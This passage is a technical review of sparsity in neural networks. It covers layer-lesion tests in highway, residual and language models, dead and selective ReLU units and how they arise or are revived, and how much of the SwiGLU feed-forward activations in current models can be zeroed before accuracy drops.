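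In the CIFAR-100 network, closing any one of the first 40 or so layers noticeably reduced performance.

| | MNIST network | CIFAR-100 network |
|---|---|---|
| Starting bias | −2 | −4 |
| Starting gate value, for a weighted sum of 0 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Gate activity for a single image | sparse | sparser |
| Layers where most outputs change | first 15 or so | first 40 or so |
| Layers that mattered when closed singly | mainly the early ones | first 40 or so |

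The network with the more tightly closed gates therefore relied on more of its layers. Two networks trained on different tasks can't establish that sparser gates generally go with greater use, but they do show that a layer with nearly closed gates can still be in use and that some layers are idle. The researchers could not have identified the network with idle layers from the gate values alone.

Srivastava and colleagues anticipated the objection that many layers might stay unused because their gates never open. They replied that deep, narrow highway networks match or beat wide, shallow ones, which would be impossible if the layers did no useful computation. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, a 32-layer highway network with about 1.25 million weights classified 91.2 percent of test images correctly, compared with 90.2 percent for a five-layer network with about 9 million weights.

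This is good evidence that depth helped in those networks, but they were convolutional (they apply small filters across the whole image), unlike the lesioned ones. Overall accuracy also doesn't measure how many layers contribute, and the MNIST lesions suggest that a network can do its task well while more than half of its layers add almost nothing. The reply is more convincing as a claim that unused layers don't reduce accuracy, although they still use computation.

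### What a single lesion can miss

In a lesion test, closing a layer may have no effect because the layer does nothing or because other layers can make up for its absence. Suppose two layers each add 1 to the same entry of the running total, and a later unit switches on whenever that entry exceeds 0.5. Closing either layer leaves the unit on, because the entry is still 1, but closing both turns it off. Srivastava and colleagues closed layers 15 to 45 one at a time, so their result doesn't establish that all 31 could safely be closed at once.

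Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted blocks from a residual network, a close relative of the highway network that has no gates. Each block adds its output to its input, as a transformer layer does. Their network had 54 blocks and an error of 6.1 percent on CIFAR-10. Deleting any single block made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that shrink the image, where performance fell modestly. Deleting ten blocks at random raised the error to about 20 percent, and deleting twenty caused a severe drop in performance. In an ordinary 15-layer network, whose layers don't add their input to their output, deleting any one layer reduced performance to chance.

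Veit and colleagues explain the resilience by counting routes. Because a signal can go through each block or around it, 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴ routes from input to output, and deleting one block leaves half of them intact. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) propose another explanation in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. They suggest that successive layers refine a shared estimate of the same features, so removing one layer leaves the next with a slightly rougher estimate that it can still use. If they are right, we should expect that removing any one of many useful layers will have only a small effect.

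Some components do nothing until another one fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that, in language models, measuring each component in the intact network can fail to distinguish these dormant backups from irrelevant components. Its method removes the main components first, then ranks the others by how much more damage their own removal does than it did in the intact network. The same problem affects experiments that remove single feed-forward units or attention heads.

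Switching off a layer can also make it look more important than it is. Later layers learned to work with a certain kind of input, and any large disturbance might disrupt them. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) controls for this in an image model by comparing the removal of a block with disturbances of the same size that are unrelated to what the block computed. The highway experiments had no such control. In the image model, later blocks partly made up for a removed block, and the controls showed that this depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance.

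Srivastava and colleagues selected their networks for low training error and measured the effect of switching off layers on the same training images. A layer that only helped the network memorise those images would have counted as important, even if it didn't help with new ones. This is a bigger concern for the CIFAR-100 result, which is the evidence that layers were needed, than for the MNIST result, where some layers made no difference even on the training images.

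### Layer removal in language models

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, 2025) ran the same test on four versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, two openly available language models with billions of weights. They set all the attention and feed-forward weights to zero, one layer at a time. In a SwiGLU layer, this makes the gate SiLU(0) = 0, so zeroing the feed-forward weights closes the gates much as in a highway network.

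The effect of removing a layer depended heavily on the task. On two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 60 to 80 percent when the researchers removed certain layers, namely layer 23 in the Qwen models and layers 15 and 18 in the Llama models. On questions about facts, removing even the most important layer lowered accuracy by only 10 to 30 percent. The critical layers were the same in the base model and in the versions with further training. Without layer 23, the Qwen models still wrote fluent text.

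In the follow-up *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, an overlapping team, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), found similar sharp drops in performance at writing code, while summarising news articles was mostly unaffected. They call single-layer lesions "diagnostic rather than predictive" because the effects of several removals need not add up, so they also removed a quarter of the layers at once from three models. Average accuracy on simple sums fell from 72.5 to 29 percent, and further training brought it back only to 51.1 percent.

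Measuring the size of a layer's contribution can't replace switching the layer off to see what changes. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much each layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 adds relative to the residual stream. The contributions dropped sharply around the middle of the network and stayed small until the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, but it changed the prediction of the next word about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The effect on words further ahead was much smaller. These results come from only ten mathematics problems.

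Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, made the most thorough check of whether the effects of removing parts of a model one at a time predict the effect of removing them together. They divided four language models, with 28 to 40 layers each, into groups of two neighbouring layers and removed every combination of up to six groups (four in the largest model). They then measured the perplexity of each of the roughly 53,000 reduced models.

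In each model, removing any one of three to five critical groups, usually the earliest, more than doubled the perplexity. The other groups looked far less important when removed singly, but removing two that were close together caused a greater loss than the sum of their single losses. In the smallest model, the gap between the actual loss and the sum of the single losses averaged 21 percent of the actual loss with two groups removed, and 50 percent with six.

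Choosing which layers to remove by adding up the effects of single lesions can therefore give poor results. When Su and colleagues removed the four groups with the smallest individual effects from the Gemma model, its perplexity was 581 percent higher than with the best choice of four groups. In the smallest Qwen model, the same procedure gave a perplexity 33 percent higher than the best choice. Groups with small individual effects tend to be neighbours, and the joint damage is greatest when the removed groups are neighbours.

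Su and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing eight of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B to remove and replace with a fitted linear map. One method removes the layers whose output is most similar to their input. These layers are the closest equivalent here to highway layers with nearly closed gates. The other method searches for the layers whose removal harms text prediction least.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity (lower is better) | Score on a test of general knowledge (chance is 25%) |
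|---|---|---|
| All 32 layers | 13.7 | 68.4% |
| Without the 8 layers that change their input least | 39.4 | 67.1% |
| Without the 8 layers that matter least for text prediction | 22.6 | 27.0% |

Removing the eight layers that changed their input least left the knowledge score almost intact but nearly tripled the perplexity. Without the eight layers that mattered least for predicting text, the model scored close to chance on the knowledge questions.

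## Are units that are off for most tokens still needed?

Removing a whole layer doesn't show which of its units mattered. Researchers have studied single units mostly in feed-forward layers with ReLU, which outputs exactly zero for inactive units and so makes them easy to count. Most recent language models use smoother activation functions such as SiLU, so many of these results come from older models.

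Exact zeros make it easy to tell dead units from selective units, which are off for most tokens but on for particular ones. Both kinds lower a layer's average activation.

### Three percent of units per token

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) trained T5-Base, a Google language model with 24 layers of 3,072 ReLU units each, to fill in missing stretches of web text. Before training, about half of the units were on for a typical token, because random weights make the input to a unit equally likely to be positive or negative. After training, an average of 2.7 percent were on across all layers, ranging from 1.1 percent in the sparsest layer to 12 percent in the densest.

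About 83 of a layer's 3,072 units, or 2.7 percent, are on for each token, but they are not the same 83 every time. Li and colleagues recorded how often each unit in the first layer of a published T5-Base was on over 409,600 tokens. A few units were on for about half of the tokens, and around 93.5 percent were on for less than 10 percent. Every unit was on for at least some tokens, and the least active was on for about 0.001 percent, or roughly four tokens. The other layers showed a similar pattern.

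T5 therefore resembles arrangement C in the earlier example, since each token turns on few units but every unit turns on for some token in the dataset. But a unit can turn on occasionally without being important. Li and colleagues also trained versions of T5 that kept only the largest activations for each token and set the rest to zero. Keeping 64 activations, about 2 percent of a layer in T5-Base, was enough to come close to the ordinary model's accuracy. This doesn't mean a layer with only 64 units would work, because a different 64 can be kept for each token.

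### Where the sparsity comes from

Nothing in the training of T5 explicitly rewards sparse activations, so Li and colleagues tested three possible sources of sparsity in a transformer that sorts images into about 21,000 classes. One possibility was that meaningful labels organise the data so well that a few units are enough to describe each image. If so, random labels should have made the activations dense. They replaced 50, 70 or 100 percent of the labels with random ones, and the share of active units fell as the noise rose to 70 percent. With all labels random, the early layers became sparser and the later ones denser, but every layer still had fewer than 10 percent of its units active.

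Natural images also have a lot of structure, which a network might compress into a few active units. The researchers therefore replaced every image with random pixels. The first four layers became sparser and the last few denser, but every layer again had fewer than 10 percent of its units on. Finally, they trained the network on an endless stream of new random images with random labels, so that it could never memorise its data. Some middle layers then had 10 to 20 percent of their units on, far below the 50 percent at the start.

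The data affected how sparse the layers became, but none of the three explanations accounted for the whole drop. Li and colleagues tentatively attribute it to the training process itself, and they support this with a theorem about the network's last layers. Suppose the output is a sum of activations aⱼ times output weights vⱼ, and the loss is half the squared distance between the output and a target y. For a unit i that is on, the slope of the loss is

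∂loss/∂aᵢ = vᵢ · (Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ − y)

Before training, the output weights are random with an average of zero, and the weights of different units are unrelated. The products vᵢ · vⱼ and vᵢ · y then average to zero, which leaves only aᵢ‖vᵢ‖². This term is positive, so making the activation smaller reduces the loss on average. An untrained unit contributes noise, and the quickest way to reduce the error is to reduce that noise. Training therefore pushes positive sums down, and ReLU sets any sum below zero to exactly zero.

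The proof covers only the last layer and the first training step, because the output weights depend on the data as soon as training begins. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that applies to deep networks at any training step. A flat minimum is a set of weights at which small changes barely affect the loss, and ordinary training tends to reach one.

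The connection to sparsity is easiest to see for one unit. If the unit is off, a small change to its input weights kᵢ doesn't affect the loss. If it is on, the effect depends on the input x and on how much the loss responds to the unit's activation. With onᵢ equal to 1 or 0,

‖∂loss/∂kᵢ‖² = onᵢ · (∂loss/∂aᵢ)² · ‖x‖²

Dividing by the last two factors gives onᵢ as a ratio. Peng and colleagues derive an averaged version, in which the share of active units equals a weighted sum of flatness measures divided by the squared sizes of the layer's inputs and of the slopes at its activations. Flatter minima and sparser activations both make the numerator smaller.

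An equation like this shows which quantities have to change together but doesn't identify the cause. Peng and colleagues found that the ratio fell during training because the denominator grew faster than the numerator, so flatness is only part of the explanation. They also changed the architecture in three ways to lower the ratio, and sparsity during use improved by at least 36 percent relative to ordinary transformers. This supports using the equation as a practical guide, but one of the changes was a new activation function, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of flatness.

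### Two layers with the same sparsity

Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer language model on web text, with 32,768 ReLU units in each layer. They counted the units that were on for one token, for at least one token in a sequence of 512, and for at least one token in a batch of 8,192. The last column is per-token use divided by batch use, which is the share of tokens for which an average unit is on, excluding units that were off for the whole batch.

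| Layer | On for one token | On somewhere in a sequence | On somewhere in a batch | Tokens for which an average used unit is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% | 31% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% | 9% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% | 9% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% | 3% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% | 3% |

For a single token, layers 0 and 5 have similar shares of their units on, at 4.1 and 3.0 percent. Over a batch, however, layer 0 used about 4,400 units and layer 5 about 31,300. Layer 0 uses a small group of units often, whereas layer 5 uses nearly all its units, each of them rarely. Someone who saw only the per-token figures might have concluded that layer 5 used fewer of its units than layer 0.

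Layer 0 became this way during training. In the first training batch, 97 percent of its units were on for at least one token. By the end, about 84 percent of its units had gone silent, and almost none had gone from silent to on. In layer 5, only 3.8 percent of units went silent, while 12.2 percent went from silent to on. A silent ReLU unit gets no gradient, but it can come back on because the earlier layers keep changing its inputs.

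A unit that stays off throughout a batch of 8,192 tokens is not necessarily dead, because the sample is small. The least active T5 unit, on for 0.001 percent of tokens, would have only about an 8 percent chance of being on in such a batch. Wild and Anderson therefore needed another way to find out whether the units that stayed off mattered.

### Removing silent units during training and before it

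Wild and Anderson ran two experiments on this question, and the results seem to conflict. In the masking experiment, they paused training at step 50,000 of a million and held the units that were silent in the current batch at zero for the rest of the run. In the retraining experiment, they counted the units each layer used by the end of a normal run, then trained a new model whose layers had exactly those widths.

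| | Masking | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Units removed | those silent in one batch | as many as had been silent in each layer |
| Share of all units | about 30% | 29% |
| Time of removal | after 5% of training | before training |
| Effect on the model | no statistical difference in accuracy | substantially worse performance |
| Further result | masking as many random units made performance collapse | each layer again left a similar share of its units unused |

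Masking the silent units did not hurt the model, but they were not simply spare capacity, because a narrower model would then have matched the original while using nearly all its units. Both results can hold because the units were removed at different times. By step 50,000, training had already determined which units the model would use, so masking removed only units that no longer contributed and that the model would not have used again. The narrower, retrained model lost its extra units before training had made that selection.

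Wild and Anderson suggest that only a certain fraction of the random starting weights in each layer suits the features that the layer learns. If so, removing the unused units after training would lose nothing, but a layer that starts with fewer units would also end up with fewer suitable ones, because the fraction stays about the same. Layer 0 shows the effect most clearly. It used 7,455 of its 32,768 units in the normal run, but only 1,364 when it started with 7,455.

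Wild and Anderson did not test this hypothesis. Another possible explanation is that units that later turn off help the others learn while they are still on. To separate the two explanations, one could retrain the narrow model from the surviving units' original starting weights. If suitable starting weights are all that matters, this model should match the wide one. The share of units used also varies between runs. Layer 0 used 13.3 percent of its units in the run in the table above and 22.7 percent in the run used for the retraining experiment, apparently with the same settings.

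The collapse under random masking is the best evidence here that a model needs its selective units. About 70 percent of all units were on somewhere in the batch, so roughly 70 percent of the randomly masked units were in use. By the end of training, the average used unit outside layer 0 was off for at least nine tokens in ten, so the masking removed a large share of the selective units. It removed tens of thousands of units at once, including some of the frequently active ones in layer 0, so the experiment doesn't measure how much any single selective unit matters.

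### Dead units and word detectors in larger models

T5 had no dead units in the layer that Li and colleagues examined, but other language models have many. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of ReLU models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopaedia articles, computer code, legal texts, forum posts and other material. In some early layers of the largest model, over 70 percent of the units were never on. In the second half of that model, practically all units were on at some point.

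The difference from T5 must come from the models or their training, not from sample size. Voita and colleagues used about 50 times as many tokens as Li and colleagues, and a larger sample can only reduce the number of units that seem dead. Small design choices can matter a lot. The OPT model with 350 million parameters had no dead units, and unlike the other sizes, it normalises its signals after each attention and feed-forward part instead of before.

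The early layers that had the most dead units also had the most selective ones. Voita and colleagues found 5,351 token detectors in the 66-billion-parameter model. These are units that turn on almost every time one of a few tokens appears and almost never otherwise. One unit in layer 10, for example, detects "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling". The detectors in any one layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens, but these tokens differed largely from layer to layer, so the detectors in all layers together covered more than 10,000.

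More than 80 percent of these detectors make the token that turned them on less likely to be predicted next. The "school" unit, for example, makes "school" less likely and "girl", "boy" and "district" more likely. The model has to predict the next token, so it eventually has to replace its representation of the current one. Such a unit is off for nearly all text but has a clear function when it is on. Voita and colleagues did not remove any detectors, however, so they don't show how much worse the predictions would be without them.

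Other units respond to a token's position in the text, not its content. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten units each turn on for particular ranges of positions. Together they cover every position, and none is redundant.

Voita and colleagues point out that a unit that was never on in their sample might still respond to a pattern too rare to appear there. The unit's weights can help determine whether it could. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and ReLU gates, in which 94.8 percent of the gate values were zero. Many gates were zero for every token. In a large fraction of the units, the gate's input weights had a length less than a thousandth of the layer's average. Such a unit cannot detect a rare pattern, because even its ideal input would barely open the gate.

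Dead units are less common in models with smooth activation functions. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found consistently few in the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and suggests that their SiLU activations are the reason. But smooth gates do not rule out dead units, as *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) shows for Rnj-1, an open model with 8.3 billion parameters and gates based on GELU, a smooth curve similar to SiLU. The paper counted a unit as dead if both its activations and its share of the learning signal were a small fraction of what was typical for the layer.

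By this definition, 5,633 of Rnj-1's 524,288 feed-forward units (about 1 percent) were dead, mostly in the first ten layers. Dewulf and colleagues repeated the count on four collections of text, two from the web, one of computer code and one of mathematics. Over 99 percent of the dead units were dead on all four, so they were probably not detectors for a specialised kind of text. In Laguna-XS.2, a mixture-of-experts model whose first layer is an ordinary feed-forward layer, about 28 percent of that layer's 8,192 units were dead. Such a layer would have a low average activation, and part of it really is idle.

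### How units die

A ReLU unit that is off for every input, called a dead unit, gets no learning signal, so training cannot turn it back on directly. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) tested whether this makes unit death irreversible, using small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Ordinary training estimates each step from a small batch of examples, which adds noise to the weights of live units but not dead ones, whose signal is exactly zero. The noise can therefore kill a live unit but cannot revive a dead one. When the experiment added random noise to all the weights equally, far fewer units stayed dead. Larger training steps and smaller batches both increased the number of deaths.

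Wild and Anderson doubt that accidents of this kind explain most of the silent units in their model. If large steps knocked units out at random, most of these units should have fallen silent when the steps were largest. Yet few did so in the first 8,000 training steps, which included the period of largest steps, and many fell silent soon after. Their comparison of step sizes fits less well with this argument. Tripling the peak step size from 0.001 to 0.003 reduced the share of units in use from 77.2 to 69.7 percent, and a further increase to 0.005 made no difference. The model with a peak of 0.003 performed best, although the model with a peak of 0.001 used more of its units.

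The position of a layer's inputs also affects how often its units are on. In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), Norton studied small networks that learn Atari video games by trial and error. The first part of each network had fixed random weights, followed by a layer of 64 ReLU units. Each unit is on for inputs on one side of a boundary and off for those on the other. If the inputs form a tight group far from zero, a randomly placed boundary usually misses the group, so the unit is on for all of them or off for all of them.

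Norton measures this with the offset, which is the distance from zero to the centre of the inputs, divided by their spread. In Pong, a game with a bright and mostly unchanging screen, the median offset was about 27.5, and between 3 and 6 of the 64 units stayed alive. Subtracting the average screen from every screen reduced the offset, and between 59 and 63 units survived. The game was the same in both cases, so the number of live units could not measure how much capacity the game required. Norton had claimed otherwise in an earlier study but withdrew the claim. The activations Norton measured in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had an offset of only 0.9, so this cause is probably weaker in language models.

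Dewulf and colleagues describe a different way that units can keep contributing little in language models trained with Muon, a popular method for computing weight updates. Muon processes the update for a whole weight matrix at once, and each unit has its own row in that matrix. A unit with a weak learning signal gets a small update, so it changes little, still contributes little and gets another weak signal. This can also happen with smooth gates, because the signal only has to be small, not zero.

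### Bringing dead units back

*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether dead units are wasted capacity, in which case preventing them would improve a model. The test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ReLU gates and 5,632 units per layer. Adding a penalty on large activations reduced the average number of units on for each token from 911 to 29. More than 30 percent of the units died, most of them within the first thousand or so of 30,000 training steps. Average accuracy on seven standard tests barely changed, from 46.4 percent without the penalty to 46.2 percent with it.

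They then trained the model again, and after every step they moved the gate weights of each dead unit slightly towards new random values. This prevented almost all deaths, whereas the first model had lost almost a third of its units. Both models had 29 units on for a token. Accuracy rose to 46.6 percent, an increase small enough to be due to chance, and the error in predicting text did not change.

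Lomeli and colleagues got a larger improvement. They trained with a random mixture of SiLU and ReLU, which lets some learning signal through for negative sums, and switched to pure ReLU for the last 5 percent of training. On twelve tests, their 3-billion-parameter model averaged 0.509, compared with 0.486 for a model that used ReLU throughout and 0.515 for one that used SiLU throughout. They attribute much of the gain over ReLU to having no dead units. But that was not enough by itself, because training with plain SiLU before the switch also eliminated dead units, and the resulting model was not competitive.

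The results for Muon are similar. Dewulf and colleagues tried two changes that give every unit an update of equal size, and both prevented dead units. A 1.1-billion-parameter model averaged 57.2 percent on eight tests with Aurora, their preferred method, 55.5 percent with the simpler method, and 56.0 percent with ordinary Muon. Aurora's advantage must therefore come at least partly from something other than keeping units alive.

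In Norton's game-playing networks, too, having more live units did not always mean better performance. In Pong, the networks with more live units learned much faster. All of them reached a score of 18 within 5 million steps, and none of the others did so in 50 million. In Breakout, subtracting the average screen also kept more units alive, but average scores did not clearly improve. In the earlier study, Pong networks with only 3 to 8 live units had reached expert play after much longer training.

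## How sparse are the gated feed-forward layers of current language models?

Most current language models use SwiGLU activations, which are almost never exactly zero, so counting zeros does not identify the inactive units. Researchers instead set activations to zero and measure how many a model can lose before its performance drops.

### Why counting zeros fails

Ge (2026), in *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers*, trained a mixture-of-experts model in which each expert has 288 SwiGLU units and 432 squared-ReLU units. Squared ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and squares positive ones. On held-out web text, 85.75 percent of the squared-ReLU activations were exactly zero, compared with 0.00000118 percent of the SwiGLU activations, or about one in 85 million. *BitSparse* (2026) reports a similar share of zeros for squared ReLU, 92.7 percent, in an 8-billion-parameter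 model.

SiLU gates are almost never exactly zero, so counting zeros would make every SwiGLU unit appear active for every token. The mean gate value can make a layer look less active than it is, because SiLU gates can be slightly negative. For example, gates of −0.2, −0.2 and 0.4 have a mean of 0 even though none of them is closed.

SwiGLU activations are very uneven even when none of them are zero. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (Ge, Yang and Nie, 2026) examines a small SwiGLU model with 30 million parameters. Only about 5 percent of the weighted sums entering the gates were above 0.88, but these accounted for 51 percent of the total squared size of the gate values and 55 percent of that of the gated products. Removing the gates' response to large positive sums raised the trained model's log-perplexity from 3.55 to 4.51 nats, so the model relied heavily on those few values.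 This reliance was not necessary, since models trained from the start with a gate that closes again for large sums ended within about 0.1 percent of the SwiGLU models' error.

### The top-p rule

Each SwiGLU unit has a gate value, an up-projection value (the signal) and their product, and only the product reaches the output weights. Szatkowski and colleagues wanted one method that would work on any of these vectors without further training. For a vector v, they use

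top-p(v) = m ⊙ v

where m is the list of 0s and 1s with the fewest 1s that satisfies

Σ mᵢ|vᵢ| ≥ p · Σ |vᵢ|

The rule ranks the entries by absolute value, keeps the largest ones until they make up a fraction p of the total, and sets the rest to zero. The sparsity is the share of entries set to zero. The next table shows the rule applied with p = 0.8 to a layer of four units.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Total size | 80% of total | Units kept | Sparsity |
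|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1 and 3 | 50% |
| Up-projection | 0.2 | 5 | 4 | −0.8 | 10 | 8 | 2 and 3 | 50% |
| Product | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.16 | 5.76 | 4.61 | 3 | 75% |

Setting a unit's gate or up-projection to zero makes its product zero, so the dropped units in every row contribute nothing for this token. The rows differ only in the rule for which units to drop. The gate row drops unit 2, whose gate is 0.1, and keeps unit 1, even though unit 2 has the larger product. The up-projection row drops unit 1 and keeps unit 2.

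The product row is the sparsest because a product is small whenever either of its factors is small. *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in a real model, Qwen3-8B. The products cluster sharply around zero with a few large values, while the entries of the layer's input are distributed more like a bell curve. If both fitted those textbook shapes exactly, the largest 30 percent of values would hold 88 percent of the total squared size for the products and 78 percent for the input.

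A single very large value can make the top-p rule discard nearly all the others. With p = 0.99, for example, the rule keeps only the first entry of (1000, 1, 1, 1). Szatkowski and colleagues found unusually high gate sparsity in a few layers of a Gemma model and attribute it to such outliers. The rule also ignores the output weights, so rescaling a unit's signal and output weights, as described earlier, can change whether the rule keeps the unit.

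Other simple rules did no better. Keeping a fixed number of the largest entries gave almost the same results, and keeping every entry above a set fraction of the largest one was worse in some cases. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on how many entries a model could do without, since a rule fitted to each layer might find more.

### Critical sparsity

To connect sparsity with performance, Szatkowski and colleagues applied the rule to one kind of vector in all of a model's feed-forward layers, with the same p in each. For a range of values of p, they measured the average share of entries set to zero and the model's accuracy. Critical sparsity is the highest share at which the model keeps at least 99 percent of its original accuracy, so a model that normally answers 70 percent of questions correctly may fall to 69.3 percent. Because the rule acts on every layer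 at once, the result includes joint effects that tests of single layers miss.

The main experiments covered 13 models from three families: Gemma 3 from Google, Llama 3.1 and 3.2 from Meta, and Qwen2.5 from Alibaba. Accuracy was the average score on nine standard tests of science knowledge, common sense, reading, general knowledge and word prediction. The table gives critical sparsity in percent for the base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The last column is for the layer's raw input, which is the token's vector before the layer multiplies it by any weights.

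| Model | Product | Gate | Up-projection | Layer input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.2 | 22.8 | 33.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6 | 28.5 | 39.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.5 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.1 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4 | 26.5 | 28.8 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.6 | 25.5 | 37.1 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 46.5 | 17.2 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
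| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50.5 | 25.9 | 35.5 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.2 | 39.6 | 43.5 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0 | 37.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.7 | 48.0 | 52.3 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 65.7 | 40.2 | 52.5 | 54.1 |

The product tolerated the most zeroing in all 13 models, between 44 and 74 percent. The gate tolerated less than the raw input in ten of them, and at most 2.2 percentage points more in the other three. This is surprising because SiLU maps every negative sum to a narrow range just below zero, while nothing comparable shrinks the input. The gate vector contains many small values, but the model needs some of the units that have them.

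### Why a small gate is a poor guide to an unneeded unit

In their *Prox* experiments, Liu and colleagues compared two existing methods, one that drops the units with the smallest gates and one that drops those with the smallest up-projections. When each method dropped about 60 percent of the units, the up-projection method scored higher in all ten models tested. Qwen3-8B, for example, averaged 76.1 on six tests with no units dropped, 73.6 with the up-projection method and 59.6 with the gate method. Choosing units by the exact product of gate and up-projection worked much better than either method. With 70 percent of the products set to zero, perplexity rose by less than 3 percent in most of the models.

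Further training can remove the gate's disadvantage, as Yin and Li (2026) found with three Llama models in *SGA-Sparse*. They kept only the units with the largest gates for each token and continued training all the weights under this restriction. In the 3-billion-parameter model with 85 percent of units dropped, choosing units by up-projection was 9.8 points more accurate than choosing by gate before this training, but 1.5 points less accurate after 10 billion tokens of it. Yin and Li suggest this is because, when the up-projection selects the units, its size affects both which units run and what they output.

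After 30 billion tokens of extra training, the smallest model kept 99.6 percent of its original accuracy with 75 percent of its units dropped. Without retraining, the critical sparsity of the same model's gates was 26.5 percent (see the table above). The accuracy comparison is not entirely fair, because the original model didn't get the extra training. On one set of science questions, the sparse model scored 67.4 percent and the original 60.4 percent. Still, the gap between 26.5 and 75 percent is large enough to show that critical sparsity describes what a particular trained model relies on, and that more training can change it.

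### Model size

Critical sparsity tends to rise with model size. The clearest case is Gemma 3, where critical sparsity for the product rises from 50 percent at 1 billion parameters to 74 percent at 27 billion. Larger models also kept their accuracy at lower values of p, meaning with a smaller fraction of the total activation size.

The largest Gemma model needs more units per layer than the smallest, even though a larger share of its activations is dispensable. At their critical sparsities, the smallest model keeps about 3,400 of its 6,912 units per layer for a typical token, and the largest keeps about 5,600 of 21,504. The largest model's layers are three times as wide, but it needs about 60 percent more units.

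Qwen2.5 is less regular. The 3B model tolerated more zeroing of the product than the 7B model, and the 14B model more than the 32B model. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute such deviations to the family's dimensions growing unevenly with model size. For example, the 32B model has twice as many units per layer as the 14B model, but the vectors entering the layers are the same length.

Random variation may contribute too, because a small fluctuation in accuracy can change the sparsity at which a model reaches a 1 percent loss. Training can also shift critical sparsity without any change in the architecture. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 3B had a critical sparsity of 59.8 percent on the product, 11 percentage points below the base version.

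Instruction training raised the figure in all three Llama models and in the larger Gemma models, to 78.8 percent at 12B and 84.1 percent at 27B. It lowered the figure in four of the six Qwen models. Szatkowski and colleagues describe the difference between base and instruction-trained models as consistent across architectures, but their results support that only for Llama and the larger Gemma models.

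### Tasks and types of model

More could generally be zeroed on easier tasks, where the intact model scores higher, but there was no clear rule, and the same model's critical sparsity could differ considerably between tests. A threshold tuned on one collection of text may therefore zero too much on another.

LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills it in over many steps instead of writing one token after another. Szatkowski and colleagues applied the rule again at each step. Critical sparsity on the product averaged 68 percent over ten tests, ranging from 51 percent on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, to 83 percent on PIQA, which asks how to do everyday physical tasks. When they also set entries of the layer's input to zero, the average fell to 57 percent.

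The evidence that diffusion models tolerate much more zeroing than models like Llama is weak. Szatkowski and colleagues call LLaDA's 68 percent substantially higher than the figures for Llama, whose 8B base model reached 52 percent, but they describe LLaDA's advantage as slight on three tests used for both models. The two averages come from different sets of tests, and the instruction-trained Llama reached 62 percent. Diffusion models may well tolerate more zeroing, since they already have to process incomplete text.

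The version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length before answering was slightly more robust to zeroing on mathematics problems than the version that answers directly. On a general knowledge test, its accuracy fell faster, largely because heavier zeroing made its answers longer and some ran past the length limit. The drop in accuracy may therefore overstate how much the zeroing damaged the model's knowledge.

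Mixture-of-experts models have sparsity at two levels. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of the 128 experts in a layer for each token. The experts' critical sparsity was comparable to that of ordinary models, so many activations are unnecessary even inside the selected experts. Their average critical sparsity hardly changed from task to task, perhaps because differences between individual experts cancel out.

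### Effective rank does not predict tolerance

Szatkowski and colleagues also computed the effective rank of the activations on WinoGrande, without setting anything to zero, and divided it by the length of the vector. This ratio fell as models grew, while critical sparsity rose. It takes less computation than the zeroing experiments but does not appear to be a reliable substitute for them. The gate vector and the product had similar effective ranks, although models tolerated much more zeroing of the product (52 percent, against 28 percent for the gate, in Llama 3.1 8B).

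Effective rank can be low whether a layer uses few or many units. Zeroing all but the largest entries tests whether those few are enough for each token.

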